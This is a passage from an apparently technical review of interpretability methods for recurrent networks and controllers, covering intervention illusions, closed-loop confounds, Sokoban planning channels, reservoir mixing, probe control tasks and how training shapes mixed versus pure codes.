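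All three swaps transfer the output perfectly. In normal operation, however, the signal reaches the output only through the third unit. The swap along (1, 1, 0)/√2 does not change that unit. It changes the output by activating the second unit, which is otherwise always zero. Removing the direction would be no better as a test, because setting the state's component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 to zero also sets the output to zero. Only the swap along (1, 0, 1)/√2 results in a state that some input could produce.

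Makelov and colleagues reported the same effect in GPT-2, a language model, when they used optimisation to search for a direction that encodes the position of a name. They found a direction that seemed to carry this information in a layer that earlier work had judged to contribute very little. They also show a case in the same task where further tests support the direction they found, and they do not reject swaps in general.

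*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects to both the evidence and the test. Wu and colleagues prefer to measure how often the swap makes the model give the predicted answer. By that measure, the suspicious directions in GPT-2 succeeded at most 4.2% of the time, although the model solves the task 91.6% of the time. They regard this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured how far the swap shifted the model's preference between the two names, and that preference can change considerably without changing the answer.

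The test compares a swap along the full direction with a swap along only the part of it that the output reads. If the second swap has a much smaller effect, the direction is classed as an illusion. Wu and colleagues show that (0, 0, 1), the direction of the unit that carries the signal, fails this test. Swapping along the part that the output reads, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gives an output of 1.8 instead of the 5 produced by the full swap. The same calculation gives 2.6 for the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, so it appears more genuine than the direction that carries the signal.

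This counterexample depends on scaling. The formula for swaps assumes directions of length 1, but the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter. If it is rescaled to length 1, the swap gives 5, and so does the corresponding swap for the misleading direction. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but in this network the discrepancy disappears. Both directions then pass the test, so neither version can distinguish them.

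Checking the parts of a direction separately distinguishes them. In the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, the first unit varies but has no effect downstream, while the second unit feeds the output but is normally always zero. Wu and colleagues would still not call the effect of the swap an illusion, because the network really does respond this way. That is fair, but normal behaviour cannot depend on a unit that is always zero, so the swap is not evidence that the network uses the direction.

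The example also applies to recurrent controllers, except that the experimenter has to check whether either the recurrent weights or the output layer reads a direction. Unconstrained networks like those of Krause and colleagues have many possible dormant pathways, because their activity stays within a few dimensions while their weights can respond to activity in many more. An algorithm that searches all directions for the most effective swap may well find one of them. Limiting the search to directions in which the state varies between natural trials makes this less likely.

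## Networks that act on their surroundings

In most of the experiments described so far, the experimenter chose every input, and the network could not affect them. When a network controls a robot or plays a game, each action affects what it receives next. Engineers call a system with this feedback *closed-loop* and one without it *open-loop*. In a closed loop, the experimenter can still choose where an episode starts, but after that the agent's *policy*, its rule for choosing actions, determines which conditions occur and how often.

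*Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments* (Ger and Barak, 2025) uses a task simple enough to work out by hand. A network pushes a mass along a line and has to bring it to rest at zero. It receives only the position, so it has to infer the velocity. Position and velocity are independent at the start of an episode but become correlated. Suppose the push is −0.2 times the position minus 0.7 times the velocity, which brings the mass to rest. After two steps, the correlation between position and velocity is −0.81, because a mass on the right is by then usually moving left. The push is also an exact weighted sum of position and velocity, so no regression that includes all three variables can separate their effects.

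If the network is linear too, the environment's state $x$ and the hidden state $h$ evolve as one system:

$$\begin{pmatrix} x_{t+1}\\ h_{t+1}\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix} A & Bz^{T}\\ mCA & W\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} x_t\\ h_t\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix $A$ describes how the mass moves on its own, and $Bz^{T}$ turns hidden activity into a force on the mass. $C$ picks out the position, $m$ feeds it to the network, and $W$ holds the recurrent weights. Ger and Barak could explain the stages of learning from the eigenvalues of the whole matrix, but not from those of $W$ alone. Networks first learned to push against the position, which made the mass swing more and more widely. Progress then stalled until they had learned to infer the velocity.

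### When the cue determines the turn

Consider an agent that always turns left at a red cue and right at a green one. Let $c$ be +1 for red and −1 for green, and let $a$ be +1 for left and −1 for right. The code again has the form $h = c\,u + a\,v + ca\,m$, where $m$ is the interaction. But this agent's policy makes $a$ equal to $c$ on every visit, so the product $ca$ is always 1 and

$$h = c\,(u+v) + m.$$

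Only two combinations of cue and turn ever occur, so a decoder for the cue also decodes the turn, and both score 100%. A pure cue code ($v = 0$) and a pure turn code ($u = 0$) produce the same data if $u + v$ is the same. The conjunction $m$ shifts activity equally in both combinations, so it looks like constant background activity. An interaction test can't be run because it needs four averages and only two are available.

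The word "turn" can also refer to two variables, the turn the network is about to choose and the turn the agent actually makes. The hidden state must contain the upcoming choice because the output layer reads it from there. If the simulation samples the action from the network's output probabilities, the hidden state before sampling can contain those probabilities but not the result. Afterwards, the result can reach the network only through its next observation or an input that reports the last action.

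Longer recordings may not help, because a trained agent often repeats itself. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, trained agents in mazes and video games and kept their hidden state when an episode ended and the environment reset. Once an agent had worked out its task, it repeated the same behaviour, and its hidden state settled into a closed loop. This happened with three recurrent architectures and two training methods. A single number, the phase, gives the agent's place in the loop. Its position, its last action and the time since the reset are all functions of the phase, so a decoder that can read the phase may appear to decode all three.

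When Li and colleagues disturbed either the hidden state or the environment, the agent soon returned to its cycle. A removed variable can therefore also return through the agent's observations. In untrained networks, small disturbances grew instead. But an untrained network also moves its agent along different paths, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the weights from the effect of the observations.

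### Breaking the link between cue and action

In a simulation, the experimenter can override the network's choice and make the agent turn right at a red cue. If the experimenter reverses the chosen turn at random on half of all visits, every combination of cue and executed turn occurs, and $u$, $v$ and $m$ can be calculated from the four averages after the turn. The cue and the *intended* turn remain inseparable, since the network still chooses left at red. Separating them requires a task in which the cue alone does not determine the turn, such as one where a context signal reverses the rule.

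Another option is to disconnect the outputs and replay recorded inputs. In a network without noise, an unedited recording reproduces the original hidden states exactly, and the confound with them, so the experimenter has to edit it, for example by following a red cue with the observations that normally come after a right turn. If the network has stored its own choice, the mismatch may disrupt its activity.

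Replay also doesn't show how well a network controls its surroundings. Ger and Barak trained one network in the closed loop and trained an identical one to copy a working controller's responses to random inputs. Partway through training, the copying network became much worse at the real task, then recovered. Its copying error fell only slightly during that recovery, so the error was a poor measure of control.

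Balancing the data after recording takes less work but is less reliable. Suppose the agent turns the "wrong" way on 1% of visits. In 10,000 visits, half of them to red cues, there are 50 exceptions for each colour, so a sample balanced across colours and turns has only 200 visits. The exceptions are also unusual because, if the simulation draws actions from the network's output probabilities, they tend to happen when the network gave the two turns similar probabilities. The experimenter could instead place the agent directly in rare situations, but the network's hidden state must then come from a history that fits them.

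A useful baseline is a decoder that receives only the last $k$ inputs and actions. If it predicts the variable as well as a decoder of the hidden state does, the result is not evidence of memory beyond $k$ steps. Without noise, the hidden state is a function of the starting state and everything the network has received since, so a sufficiently flexible decoder given all of this information can always do at least as well as one that reads the hidden state. If the hidden-state decoder outperforms a simple decoder with a short history, the network has either kept information for longer than $k$ steps or put it into a form that is easier to decode.

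Neighbouring steps of an episode resemble each other, so the training and test sets should come from different episodes. Variables that change slowly across trials can also produce false correlations. Suppose a unit's activity and a task variable are unrelated, but each has a correlation of 0.9 between one trial and the next. For estimating the correlation between them, 500 trials then give about as much information as 52 independent ones, and a standard test at the 5% level finds a relationship about half the time. Shuffling the trials hides this problem because it removes the correlation between successive trials, which taking the variable from a different session preserves.

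### Choices and values across trials

The value of an action is a slow variable of this kind, because an animal or agent revises it a little after each outcome. Hattori and Komiyama, in *Context-dependent persistency as a coding mechanism*, compared mice and recurrent networks on the same task. The mice licked left or right for water. On each trial, a reward was assigned to one side with 60% probability and to the other with 10%, or with 52.5% and 17.5%, and these probabilities changed every 60 to 80 trials without a signal.

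The networks had 100 tanh units and ten time steps per trial. They received the last choice and its outcome at the step right after the choice, and zeros at every other step, so for most of the trial a decoder could not read the history of choices from the current input. Some networks learned from near-optimal choices. Others learned to reproduce 50,472 choices made by expert mice, with the mice's choices and rewards as input. These networks then performed the task on their own and earned rewards at the same rate as the mice.

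Hattori and Komiyama estimated the two action values, $Q_L$ and $Q_R$, by fitting a learning model to the choices. For the mice, they then regressed each neuron's activity on the choice $C$, the difference $\Delta Q = Q_L - Q_R$, the value of the chosen side $Q_{ch}$ and the sum $\Sigma Q$. Neurons in all six cortical areas they studied encoded $\Delta Q$. In the retrosplenial cortex, the same neurons encoded it reliably throughout the trial, while in the other areas the code was less stable. The trained networks also developed a persistent code, although nothing in their training required one.

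The regression seems to test only single variables, since it contains no products. But if $C$ is +1 for left and −1 for right, then

$$Q_{ch} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\Sigma Q + C\,\Delta Q),$$

so a neuron with a nonzero coefficient for chosen value is conjunctive for choice and value difference. For the networks, the analysis followed $\Delta Q$ and did not pursue this combination.

The shape of the networks' activity suggests that they may also encode a conjunction of value and time within the trial. In the retrosplenial cortex, activity traced a loop on each trial and moved along the value axis after the outcome. The loops for different values had about the same diameter, so together they formed a cylinder, as an additive code for value and time would produce. In the networks, the diameter depended on $\Delta Q$, and loops that change size with value require an interaction between value and time.

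Value and choice are easier to separate in the networks than in mice, because each agent drew its choice at random from its output probability. The networks also persistently encoded the activity of the output unit, which sets that probability directly, so the estimate of $\Delta Q$ was not the only evidence.

The mouse statistics are less reliable because the chance level came from shuffling values across trials. The count of value neurons may therefore be too high, but this would not explain why one area had a more persistent code than the others.

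Finding value signals in a group of units also doesn't show that the units' function depends on them. When Hattori and Komiyama passed retrosplenial activity through five recurrent layers with nonspecific connections, they could still find value signals downstream, though in fewer units and less persistently.

### Tracking an odour plume

Singh, van Breugel and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent behavior and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking turbulent plumes*, trained agents to fly to the source of a simulated odour. Each network had 64 tanh units, with no biological limits on their connections. It received the local odour concentration and the wind velocity relative to the agent's head, and controlled turning and forward speed. The researchers trained 14 recurrent agents and analysed the best five. They tested each one from the same 240 starting points in every wind condition, using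 all combinations of 15 locations, eight headings and two moments in the plume's development. The starting conditions were therefore balanced, but the conditions each agent met afterwards depended on its own movements.

The odour arrives in separate puffs, so a single reading says little about where the plume is. Linear fits related the hidden activity to two running averages:

| Variable | Best averaging window | Mean R² over five agents |
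|---|---|---|
| Odour concentration | 0.3 seconds | 0.91 |
| Encounters with odour | 1.9 seconds | 0.59 |

The activity also varied with the agent's heading and with the time since it last met the odour.

These variables need different baselines. An average over 0.3 seconds covers only about seven inputs, so the current concentration may already predict much of it. When the wind direction is constant, a decoder could infer the heading from the input alone, because the input includes the wind's direction relative to the head. Trials in which the wind changes are therefore a better test for heading.

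Singh and colleagues compared the recurrent agents with feedforward agents given 2 to 12 steps of past input. The recurrent agents generally found the source more often, especially when the wind changed direction, and among the feedforward agents a longer history helped most in those conditions. Twelve steps are about half a second, so the comparison supports a role for longer memory, but it doesn't show what that memory contains.

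Singh and colleagues trained a classifier to predict an agent's actions, to connect the variables with behaviour. Its accuracy was 10–18% higher when it received the two averages, the heading and the time since the last odour as well as the current inputs. Actions therefore depend on more than the current inputs, but any variable correlated with what the network uses could improve the prediction. The researchers acknowledge that correlations between the features make the importance scores approximate.

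The loops in the hidden state raise the same difficulty. An agent that had lost the plume for more than about a second often flew in spirals or swung from side to side, and its hidden state moved around a loop. But flying in a spiral rotates the wind relative to the head, so the input is periodic too. Disconnecting the outputs and holding the input constant would show whether the network can produce the loop without periodic input.

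In a constant wind, flying upwind is the same as flying along the plume towards its source, so the two variables are confounded. Turning the wind by 45 degrees separated them, because the older part of the plume still pointed in its original direction. The agents mostly followed the plume's centreline, at about 45 degrees to the current wind. This shows what guided their flight, but not which units were responsible. The analyses of hidden activity tested for single variables, not for combinations such as a response to odour that depended on heading.

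### Plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. A type of recurrent agent called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) plays it well after learning only from rewards. The agent has three recurrent layers that each update three times per move. Each layer is laid out like the board, with 32 *channels*, or units, at each square and the same weights at all squares.

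In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues asked whether such an agent represents its future moves. They gave every square two labels: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either label could also be "never". The labels were based on what the agent went on to do, so they reflect its policy as well as the puzzle.

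A linear decoder received the 32 activities at one square. Bush and colleagues trained it on 3,000 episodes and tested it on 1,000 episodes from a separate set of levels. Most squares had the label "never", so they used the *macro F1 score*, which combines precision and recall for each label and then weights all labels equally. Always answering "never" scores only 0.19 on this measure when that label covers 90% of squares.

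Decoders that read the hidden state scored far higher than decoders that read the board. But the board decoders received only one square or a three-by-three patch, while the recurrent layers had gathered information from much further away. The gap shows that the agent brings distant information to each square, which a planning agent must do but agents that don't plan might do too.

Forcing the agent to stand still for five steps gave stronger evidence. The network completed 15 more updates during those steps, and the decoders became steadily better at predicting the agent's later moves. The board did not change, so the improvement had to come from computation inside the network.

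Bush and colleagues then tried to change the agent's plan. They built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the decoder's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and also added the direction for the first move of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route.

| Layer | Agent's route: decoder directions | Agent's route: random directions | Box's route: decoder directions | Box's route: random directions |
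|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random directions were similar in length to the trained ones. Their results for the agent's route varied widely, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points over five sets, so some random directions were quite effective. The trained and random directions differed most clearly for boxes in the third layer. The 200 levels of each type were 25 designs in eight orientations, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests.

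Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could often read the plan without a decoder. They inspected all 96 channels of another DRC agent and labelled 59 as *path channels*, which are active at a square if the agent or a box will later leave it in a particular direction. To test the channels, they erased what each had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute its activity from the current observation. This removes a channel's memory but keeps its response to the current input, whereas ordinary silencing would remove both. Erasing the memory of all path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. The reduction was 10.5% for the other 37 channels and 41.3% for a random 37 of the path channels.

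Taufeeque and colleagues also edited channels to make the agent take a different action. For box movement, this worked 86.3% of the time with the box-movement channels and 82.5% with decoder directions, and the stated uncertainties overlap. The difference was much clearer for agent movement, at 53.2% against 20.7%. They conclude that decoders also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan, though the evidence for this is better for agent movement than for box movement.

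Neither study ran an interaction test, but both examined a kind of conjunction. A plan pairs squares with directions, as in "push right from this square", and separate lists of squares and directions would lose those pairings. The DRC agent's architecture copies each channel to every square, so the agent has units for every pairing without having to learn this conjunction. The network did learn to distinguish plans for different times. When two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, separate long-term channels hold the later move until the earlier one is complete.

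The interventions also suggest an interaction. Taufeeque and colleagues say the channels for agent movement scored low because they affect the action only when the agent is not pushing a box. Editing these channels separately when the agent is pushing a box and when it is not would test this directly.

### Controllers for bodies

Walking makes variables even more strongly correlated, since joint angles, speeds and ground contacts repeat with every stride. *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) examines a recurrent network that predicts the movement of four-legged robots with different bodies. In plots of its recurrent state, each body occupied its own region, and forward speed varied smoothly within each region. The network receives a description of the body at every step, so the separation by body is not evidence of memory.

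The plots also do not show whether the direction that encodes speed depends on the body, which would make the code conjunctive. Testing a speed decoder on bodies left out of its training would help answer this.

*Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller* (2026) controls a simulated humanoid with a recurrent core of 3,609 units, whose labels come from a map of neural wiring. The core is heavily constrained, with 101,263 nonzero recurrent weights, less than 1% of those possible. The paper uses interventions to analyse pathways through the controller. These interventions can establish which connections matter for walking, but a pathway need not correspond to a single task variable or to a particular combination of variables.

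The clearest test for conjunctions in a movement controller comes from an open-loop network. In *Neural geometry from mixed sensorimotor selectivity for predictive sensorimotor control*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues studied monkeys that reached for a target moving around a circle, and trained 200-unit networks to produce the hand's velocity. The networks received the target's location, a signal to start and the intended interception point, but no feedback about the hand.

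The analysis distinguished whether target speed added a constant to a unit's response to reach direction, multiplied that response, or shifted the preferred direction. Adding a constant is linear mixing, and the other two are interactions. For 1,162 neurons in the monkeys, a model using direction alone had an average adjusted R² of 0.34. Allowing an added constant raised it to 0.41, multiplication to 0.46, and a shift to 0.47, while a model with all three reached 0.55.

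The trained networks contained units of all three kinds. For each target speed, the population states for different reach directions formed an ellipse. The ellipse tilted by about 0.15 degrees for every degree per second of target speed, or about 36 degrees at 240 degrees per second. Reach direction is easy to decode from these networks because the intended interception point is one of their inputs, but the change in tilt shows that target speed alters how they encode direction.

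## What untrained networks and training choices contribute

The trained reaching networks contained units whose response to direction depended on target speed. A random network with the same inputs would probably contain such units too, because a nonlinear unit that receives two signals usually combines them. A conjunction in a controller is therefore weak evidence of learning until the experimenter has compared the controller with a similar network not trained on the task. Even a conjunction produced by training may depend on the initial weights or the penalties used in training.

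### Mixing before learning

Suppose a network of tanh units receives a variable $a$ at one step and $b$ at the next, each −1 or +1. At the second step, a unit receives $b$ from the input and a trace of $a$ from other units, so its response has the form

$$r = \tanh(pa + qb + c).$$

Random weights determine $p$ and $q$, while $c$ combines the unit's bias with any other input that is on. Like the tanh unit with a bias in the single-unit tests, this unit has an interaction unless $p$, $q$ or $c$ is zero, which rarely happens by chance in a well-connected network. At later steps, units also receive the outputs of units that already combine $a$ with $b$, so the mixing spreads.

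A *reservoir* is a recurrent network that relies on this mixing. Its input and recurrent weights are random, and training changes only the output weights. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* used a reservoir of 1,000 tanh units with a time constant of 375 milliseconds. The largest eigenvalue of the recurrent weights had an absolute value of 0.9, so activity faded when the input stopped. If that eigenvalue is real and positive, the slowest pattern of weak activity takes 375/(1 − 0.9) = 3,750 milliseconds to shrink to 37% of its starting size. A trial lasted 5,550 milliseconds, so a trace of one trial could remain in the next.

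The task required such traces. The network, like the monkeys it modelled, had to find the one rewarded target among four by trial and error and then keep choosing it. The current input did not show whether the network was still searching or already repeating a rewarded choice, because that depended on earlier rewards. On average across 30 random networks, 97.5% of units distinguished these two phases, 99.8% distinguished the chosen targets, and 99.9% passed the interaction test, which means they combined phase with choice.

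These networks were partly trained. The output units had learned the task, and their activity fed back into the reservoir, so the hidden units received the chosen target from a trained part of the network. The result shows that combining choice with phase did not require trained recurrent weights, but it leaves open whether a network with no training at all would carry the same information.

The count also depended heavily on noise. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the inputs lowered the share of units with the interaction to 74%, and the share whose interaction changed during the trial from 99% to 15%. In the monkeys, 33% of 85 neurons had the interaction and 16% had one that changed during the trial. Stronger noise brought the network's counts closer to the monkeys' overall, but the network then performed poorly.

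A reward during the search phase is an especially important conjunction for the task because it is the signal to stop searching. After correction for multiple tests, only 0.24% of units responded more strongly to this first reward than to both later rewards and unrewarded choices, which is no more than expected by chance. Yet an extra linear readout trained to detect the first reward succeeded in all 30 networks, so a search for specialised units would have missed a conjunction that the output layer could easily have used.

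Random wiring can produce less mixing than a brain. In 2017, Lindsay and colleagues compared prefrontal recordings with model cells that received random feedforward inputs, and found significantly more mixed selectivity in the recordings. Adding a Hebbian rule, which strengthens connections between cells that are active together, raised the model's mixed selectivity and brought it closer to the data. These findings do not contradict the reservoir result, which is a count of units that pass a significance test without noise. Lindsay and colleagues compared the amount of mixing after matching the model's other parameters to the data.

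Random mixing does not make every task solvable. In *Functional differentiations in evolutionary reservoir computing networks*, Yamaguti and Tsuda (2020) gave small reservoirs an input in which each spatial pattern was multiplied by a temporal one. The networks performed poorly even with trained output weights, so the recurrent connections had to change as well.

### Building a fair baseline

A useful baseline differs from the trained controller in as few ways as possible. It has the same architecture, activation function, number of units, inputs and noise. The experimenter fits the same decoder to it, on the same trials and with the same method for choosing the regularisation. Several versions of the weights are possible, and each isolates a different effect of training:

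| Weights of the baseline network | What a difference from the trained controller reflects |
|---|---|
| Fresh random weights from the distribution used to start training | Training as a whole |
| Random input and recurrent weights, trained output weights | Training of the input and recurrent weights |
| Trained recurrent weights in shuffled order | The arrangement of the recurrent weights, apart from their sizes |

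The shuffled version is worth including because training often makes weights larger. Larger weights push units further along the curve of their activation function, which can strengthen interactions, and can make the effects of past inputs last longer. A controller may then appear to have learned a conjunction when training has only made its weights larger.

In a closed loop, the untrained network should receive a replay of the trained agent's inputs, because its own actions would lead it into different situations.

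A linear decoder may already score close to 100% on the untrained network. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that a linear decoder could recover a simple input feature from the last hidden layer of an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. The score for a trained network cannot be much higher, even if its signal for the feature is far stronger. Adding noise to both networks' recorded activity, or leaving out whole conditions, leaves room for a difference to appear. If the trained network scores below the untrained baseline, this suggests that training suppressed a variable the task does not need.

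### Decoding arbitrary labels

An untrained network shows how much information is available without learning. A different control tests how much the decoder could have learned by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained decoders to read a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from ELMo, an early language model. They also assigned each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label and trained the same decoders to predict it. These labels have no linguistic meaning, so a decoder has to memorise them word by word.

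| Decoder | Parts of speech | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Hewitt and Liang call the difference *selectivity*, a separate concept from the selectivity of units. The three decoders label parts of speech equally well, but the large nonlinear one can also memorise almost any label, so its success is weaker evidence about the language model. Dropout, a common regularisation method that randomly switches off some of a decoder's inputs or units during training, did not reliably increase the decoders' selectivity.

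The control can also reverse a comparison between parts of a network. Linear decoders were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer had the larger gap between accuracy on the real labels and accuracy on random ones (31.4 points against 26.0). This is probably because word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a decoder memorise labels. A controller may show the same effect while a stimulus is still in the input.

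In a controller, a condition takes the place of a word, so all trials of one condition should share one random label. If the variable changes during the trial, the random labels must change too. *Refit the Probe* (2026) moved whole sequences of labels from one input sequence to another, which preserves how the labels change from step to step. For a two-valued variable, decoders trained on the moved labels scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, while decoders for the real labels scored at least 99.97%.

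A decoder can also succeed by using the time within the trial, if the variable's average changes with time. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested for the equivalent problem in language models by shuffling labels only among states at the same position in a sequence. This preserves each position's success rate but removes any other relationship between states and labels. All 50 decoders in the main analysis scored higher with the real labels than with the shuffled ones. For a controller, the experimenter would shuffle labels among states from the same time step.

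Researchers disagree about what the control task measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are unlike any real linguistic task because pure memorisation is the best way to solve them. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the language model had random weights. This accuracy therefore depends on the representation as well as the decoder.

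That dependence creates a problem for detecting conjunctive coding. Averaged over the three equal splits of four conditions, a linear decoder's accuracy is 91.7% for a noiseless pure code and 100% for the conjunctive code $(a, b, ab)$. The decoder recovers $a$ perfectly from both, so its accuracy on $a$ is 8.3 points above the average for the pure code and equal to the average for the conjunctive code. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, treats a small difference as a sign that the decoder may have exploited spurious features. In a controller, it may instead mean that the code is conjunctive. Running the decoder on the values of $a$ and $b$ alone separates these explanations. If it still fits random labels, the decoder must be combining the variables itself.

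### What makes trained units pure or mixed

The size of the initial weights affects how much of the random mixing survives training. Take a linear network with one hidden layer of $N$ units, and let all its weights have a size of about $\sigma$. If every output weight changes by $\delta$ in the helpful direction, the output changes by about $N\sigma\delta$. Changing the output by 1 therefore requires a relative change in each weight of

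$$\frac{\delta}{\sigma} = \frac{1}{N\sigma^2}.$$

With 100 units, this is 1% when $\sigma = 1$, so the hidden code can stay almost as it was, but 100% when $\sigma = 0.1$, so learning has to reshape the network. In 2022, Flesch and colleagues examined this contrast in feedforward networks that learned context-dependent decisions. The hidden layer kept a random, high-dimensional expansion of its inputs when the initial weights were large. When they were small, hidden units came to respond more strongly to the relevant features, and the network represented the two contexts in orthogonal subspaces. A controller that started with large weights may therefore contain many conjunctions that training neither created nor removed.

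A penalty on activity can favour pure units if activity cannot be negative. To represent two independent binary variables, $a$ and $b$, each $\pm 1$, a pure code can use the activities $a + 1$ and $b + 1$, which are never negative. Their summed squared activity averages 4. The linear mixed code uses $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$, which go down to $-\sqrt{2}$, so each unit needs a larger constant, and the average rises to 6. The mixed code therefore has a 50% larger penalty for the same distances between conditions. Whittington and colleagues derived a general result of this kind in 2023, and Ostojic and Fusi also link the alignment of codes with single units to non-negative activity and low metabolic energy use. Tanh units can have negative activity and need no constant, so the penalty is the same for both codes.

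An activity penalty can favor the mixed code instead if some combinations never occur. Suppose $a$ and $b$ can each be −1, 0 or +1, but exactly one of them is nonzero at any time. The pure code $(a+1, b+1)$ then has an average penalty of 3. The mixed code needs a constant of only $1/\sqrt{2}$ per unit, and its average penalty is 2. Whether an activity penalty produces pure units therefore depends on which conditions training includes. The effect may also be weak in practice, as it was in the 20-task networks of Yang and colleagues.

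Yamaguti and Tsuda changed the required output while keeping the inputs the same. Their networks received the product of one of three spatial patterns and one of three temporal patterns. In the separation task, the outputs had to identify each pattern. In the combination task, they had to detect particular pairs of patterns. A genetic algorithm repeatedly kept the best networks, altered their recurrent weights and retrained the output weights. Each network had 64 tanh units. Half received the input, and the other half fed the output.

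Yamaguti and Tsuda measured how much information each unit's activity carried about the spatial pattern and about the temporal pattern. In the separation task, units in the output half that carried much information about one pattern tended to carry little about the other, and the correlation between the two measures fell to about −0.4, averaged over 20 runs. The combination task produced no negative correlation, and many units carried information about both patterns.

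The inputs were already products of the two patterns, so the separation task required networks to undo a conjunction. In the combination task, the algorithm changed the target pairs in every generation, so it selected networks whose output weights could learn many pairings. This would favour flexible mixing over a code for any particular pair. But the measure does not distinguish linear from nonlinear mixing, because it treats the two patterns one at a time.

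Separation was clearer in networks of 32 or 64 units than in networks of 128, and penalising the weights of the larger networks increased it. The larger networks were more accurate despite their weaker separation, so good performance did not require pure units.

Noise can push in either direction. Noise in the units favours nonlinear mixing, because it increases the distance between conditions for a given amount of activity. Noise in the weights limits what the hidden layer can contain. Let a unit have the activity $sx$ and the output weight $1/s$, so that the output is $x$ for any $s$. If both its input and output weights vary randomly with variance $\varepsilon^2$, the output error at $x = 1$ has a variance of about

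$$\varepsilon^2\left(s^2 + \frac{1}{s^2}\right).$$

This is $2\varepsilon^2$ when $s = 1$ and $9.1\varepsilon^2$ when $s = 3$, so with noise, $s$ can no longer be chosen freely. Noise also makes unneeded variables harmful. A unit can hold one without affecting the output if the unit's output weight is exactly zero, but noise in that weight adds some of the variable to the output.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) analyses linear networks with two layers of weights and supplements the mathematics with simulations of nonlinear networks. It finds that networks can compute the same function with different representations, or different functions with similar representations. Networks that tolerate noise in their weights have much less freedom in their representations, which must be specific to the task. Similar representational geometry in two controllers may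 therefore reflect a shared need for robustness as well as a shared function.

### Different solutions to one task

Recurrent networks have an additional freedom, because they can hold the same information over time in different ways. Ghazizadeh and Ching, in *Slow manifolds in recurrent networks encode working memory efficiently and robustly*, trained 1,524 networks on one memory task. Each network received a stimulus, remembered it through a delay, received a second stimulus and produced a response that depended on both. Ghazizadeh and Ching then stopped each trial at the end of the delay and let the network run without further input. They found four mechanisms:

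| What the activity does without further input | Networks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at a fixed point that stores the memory | 703 | 46% |
| Drifts to a fixed point that is the same for every stimulus | 534 | 35% |
| Settles into a repeating cycle | 182 | 12% |
| Approaches a fixed point or a cycle, depending on the stimulus | 105 | 7% |

A linear decoder applied during the normal delay could miss these differences, because the training method encouraged every network to keep a steady linear readout of the memory even as single units' activity rose and fell. Longer delays revealed them. Networks that stored the memory at a fixed point still worked when the delay was five times the normal length, while drifting networks worked only up to twice the normal length before their activity moved too far from the correct pattern. However, drifting networks performed far better when noise was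 added to the first stimulus, because noise could push the fixed-point networks towards the fixed point for a different memory.

Ghazizadeh and Ching deliberately varied the networks' initial properties, so the percentages do not measure how often each type of solution would arise naturally. Networks with strong feedback from the output to the hidden layer tended to store memories at fixed points. As this feedback became weaker, only the drifting and cyclic solutions remained. The sparsity of the initial connections made no significant difference. Random variation alone can also change the solution. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found qualitatively different solutions among networks trained with identical settings, even though their outputs agreed on the training inputs.

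The choice of solution also determines which directions of activity control the output. For example, a noiseless linear network could remember a number $z$ for three steps in two ways. One unit could hold $z$ throughout, or a chain of three units could pass it along and multiply it by ten each time. In both cases, the output at the third step is $z$.

| | One unit | Chain of three units |
|---|---|---|
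| Activity at steps 1, 2 and 3 when z = 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.01, 0.1, 1 |
| Effect on the output of adding 1 to the active unit | 1, 1, 1 | 100, 10, 1 |
| Summed squared activity | 3 | 1.01 |
| Output variance if each unit has noise of variance σ² at each step | 3σ² | 10,101σ² |

The chain uses a third of the activity but is thousands of times more sensitive to noise. Its last unit accounts for 99% of the summed squared activity, and its first for about 0.01%. Keeping only the largest principal component would discard the first unit, yet silencing that unit at the first step erases the memory completely.

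Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks*, derived this trade-off for linear networks that recall a number after a delay $\tau$. Let $x(t)$ be the activity caused by a stimulus of size 1, and let $q(t)$ list how strongly a small push to each unit at time $t$ would affect the final output. In a linear network that solves the task, $q(t)\cdot x(t) = 1$ throughout the delay, as in every column of activities and effects in the table. If $x$ is small, $q$ must therefore be large. Adding up the squared sizes over time gives

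$$E_x\,E_q \ge \tau^2,$$

where $E_x$ is the cost of activity and $E_q$ measures sensitivity to noise.

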